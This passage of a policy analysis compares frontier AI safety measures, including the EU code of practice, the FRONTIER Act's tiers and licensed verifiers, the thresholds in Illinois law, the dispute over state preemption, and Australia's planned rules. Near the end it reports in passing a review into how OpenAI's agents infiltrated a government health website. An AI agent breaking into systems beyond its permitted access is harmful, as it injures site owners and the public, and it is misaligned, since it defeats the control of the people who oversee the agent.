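Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until a formal European standard replaces it. A company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show the European Commission that it complies. Signatories therefore get more certainty and probably less paperwork, but victims can still sue them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the whole Act.

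This arrangement avoids several of the problems with the Lakeside Charter. No competitor has to vouch for an applicant, and a company can stay out without breaking the law. But a company the size of Meta can easily pay lawyers and engineers to prove compliance in its own way, while a start-up may have to sign because it can't afford to do the same.

The Act's duties for these models apply regardless of the developer's revenue. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the exemption does little for developers of frontier open-weight models.

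### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than California by requiring outside checks of the largest developers. Each of its three tiers includes the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
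| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework. Because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly, the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would no longer fully control the standard.

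The IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This test is hard to apply consistently, because two IVOs could agree on the chance of an attack and still disagree about the value of a medical discovery. A very useful model could also pass with more risk than a less useful one.

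The bill gives IVOs a better reason to be honest than Ball's plan does. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a good enough remedy, and the developer had failed to act. Reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to press for changes. However, IVOs might write long reports that list every imaginable weakness, since they could lose their licences for leaving one out.

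However, the developer would choose its own IVO. Very few companies would be in the top tier, so losing one client could seriously hurt an IVO. The bill would bar IVOs with conflicts of interest, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that a federal watchdog would report every year on IVOs' independence.

A developer that broke these rules could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The government could also temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for ignoring the order. Trahan's summary mentions no safe harbour in return for compliance.

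The non-profit Fathom (2026), where Ball was a fellow, welcomed the bill because it would license competing verifiers. It asked for stronger powers to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than only when a catastrophe was imminent.

### Who falls below the threshold

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety law, has a revenue threshold of $500 million. Consider two invented companies that have each trained a model above 10²⁶ operations:

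| | Revenue | AI development spending over three years | Illinois threshold | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | $60 million over three years | $2 billion | Below | Large |
| Software company | $600 million a year | $400 million | Above | Frontier developer only |

The laboratory could have the more dangerous model long before it earned much money. The FRONTIER Act would cover it because the large tier requires little revenue but high spending. This approach seems better, since a company that can spend $2 billion on AI can surely pay for an audit.

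A different weakness of the bill is that officials could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This would keep the duties from spreading to small companies as computing became cheaper. But if better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to that model. Ball warns that thresholds based on training have already failed in a similar way, because some of them would have missed early reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier.

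Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that differing state laws are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair objection to rules that cover every company with an AI product, but it is less convincing against frontier safety laws that exempt most small businesses.

### The dispute over state laws

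As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents or be transparent about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text.

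The bill may lose some Republican support because of the change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the revisions and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump could still veto it.

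### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would write mandatory safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes six duties. Companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties.

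The government has not yet published draft legislation, thresholds or the size of the penalties. It is therefore too early to know which companies would be exempt, or whether certification elsewhere would count as proof of compliance.

A parliamentary committee also recommended "limited use protections", which would restrict how the government could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The November announcement didn't mention them, but the government has agreed to explore similar protections. These would be much narrower than Ball's safe harbour. A company could report a near miss without giving prosecutors evidence to use against it, but people harmed by the company could still sue.

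The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who writes the standard | Who is exempt | Can a company comply without joining or signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Proposal | Licensed private bodies | Anyone that doesn't opt in | Yes, but without the safe harbour |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | The state sets rules for auditors, who also draw on existing standards | All developers, since audits are optional | Yes |
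| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed | State legislators | Developers below the $500 million threshold | The law doesn't depend on membership of a charter |
| EU code of practice | In use | Independent experts | The safety chapter is only for models with systemic risk | Yes, by other adequate means |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | Developers, within government minimums; IVOs propose their own tests | Companies that have trained no model above 10²⁶ operations | No charter to join, but very large developers must use a licensed IVO |
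| Australia's plan | Announced, with no draft law | Government, with details undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Do voluntary schemes delay laws or prepare them?

Critics worry that companies adopt voluntary standards to tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. A company could gain from this, but it could also gain from a charter that shapes a future law. Suppose a law would cost a company $50 million and has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $30 million. A charter costs the company $10 million.

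| Effect of the charter | Expected cost of the law | Total with the charter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of a law to 30% | $15 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Persuades legislators to copy methods the company already uses, so the law costs it $30 million | $18 million | $28 million | $2 million |

Signing a charter is weak evidence of a company's motive. Its reaction to a bill that would make its promises compulsory is better evidence, because a company that signed only to prevent regulation would probably oppose the bill. Anthropic supported California's SB 53. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo names disclosure, transparency and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support. But a developer may support a federal bill mainly because it would replace stricter state laws, so the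 bill's other provisions matter too.

The content of the bills is the clearest evidence that voluntary work lays the groundwork for legislation. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* recommends a law that would make large developers publish safety frameworks and test results, let them redact trade secrets, and penalise false statements about compliance. The FRONTIER Act includes all of these provisions in some form. Legislators could start from documents that companies had already written.

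A template can also steer legislators towards rules that companies find comfortable. Anthropic's proposal has no outside audit and gives a company 30 days to correct a violation. The FRONTIER Act adds auditors, IVOs and emergency orders, so its drafters evidently didn't feel bound by the industry's template.

The evidence that voluntary commitments delay legislation is mostly about timing. More than three years after the White House commitments of 2023, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier safety. The White House accord again favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But political opposition could have blocked a federal law even without the companies' promises, and California regulated the same companies despite those promises.

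Regulation of the activities covered by Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, grew enormously after the programme began, so it didn't prevent regulation. Nobody knows whether the rules would have come sooner without the programme.

Accidents may affect the timing of legal requirements more than charters do. Australia announced its plan the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. Accidents can't fully explain the timing, though, because Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft with many of the FRONTIER Act's provisions in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

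Voluntary schemes seem to have supplied much of the content of AI safety law, but their effect on its timing is unclear. The risk of delay would be greatest if Congress blocked state laws and left companies' federal duties voluntary. The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked some state laws but replaced them with federal duties and fines. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.
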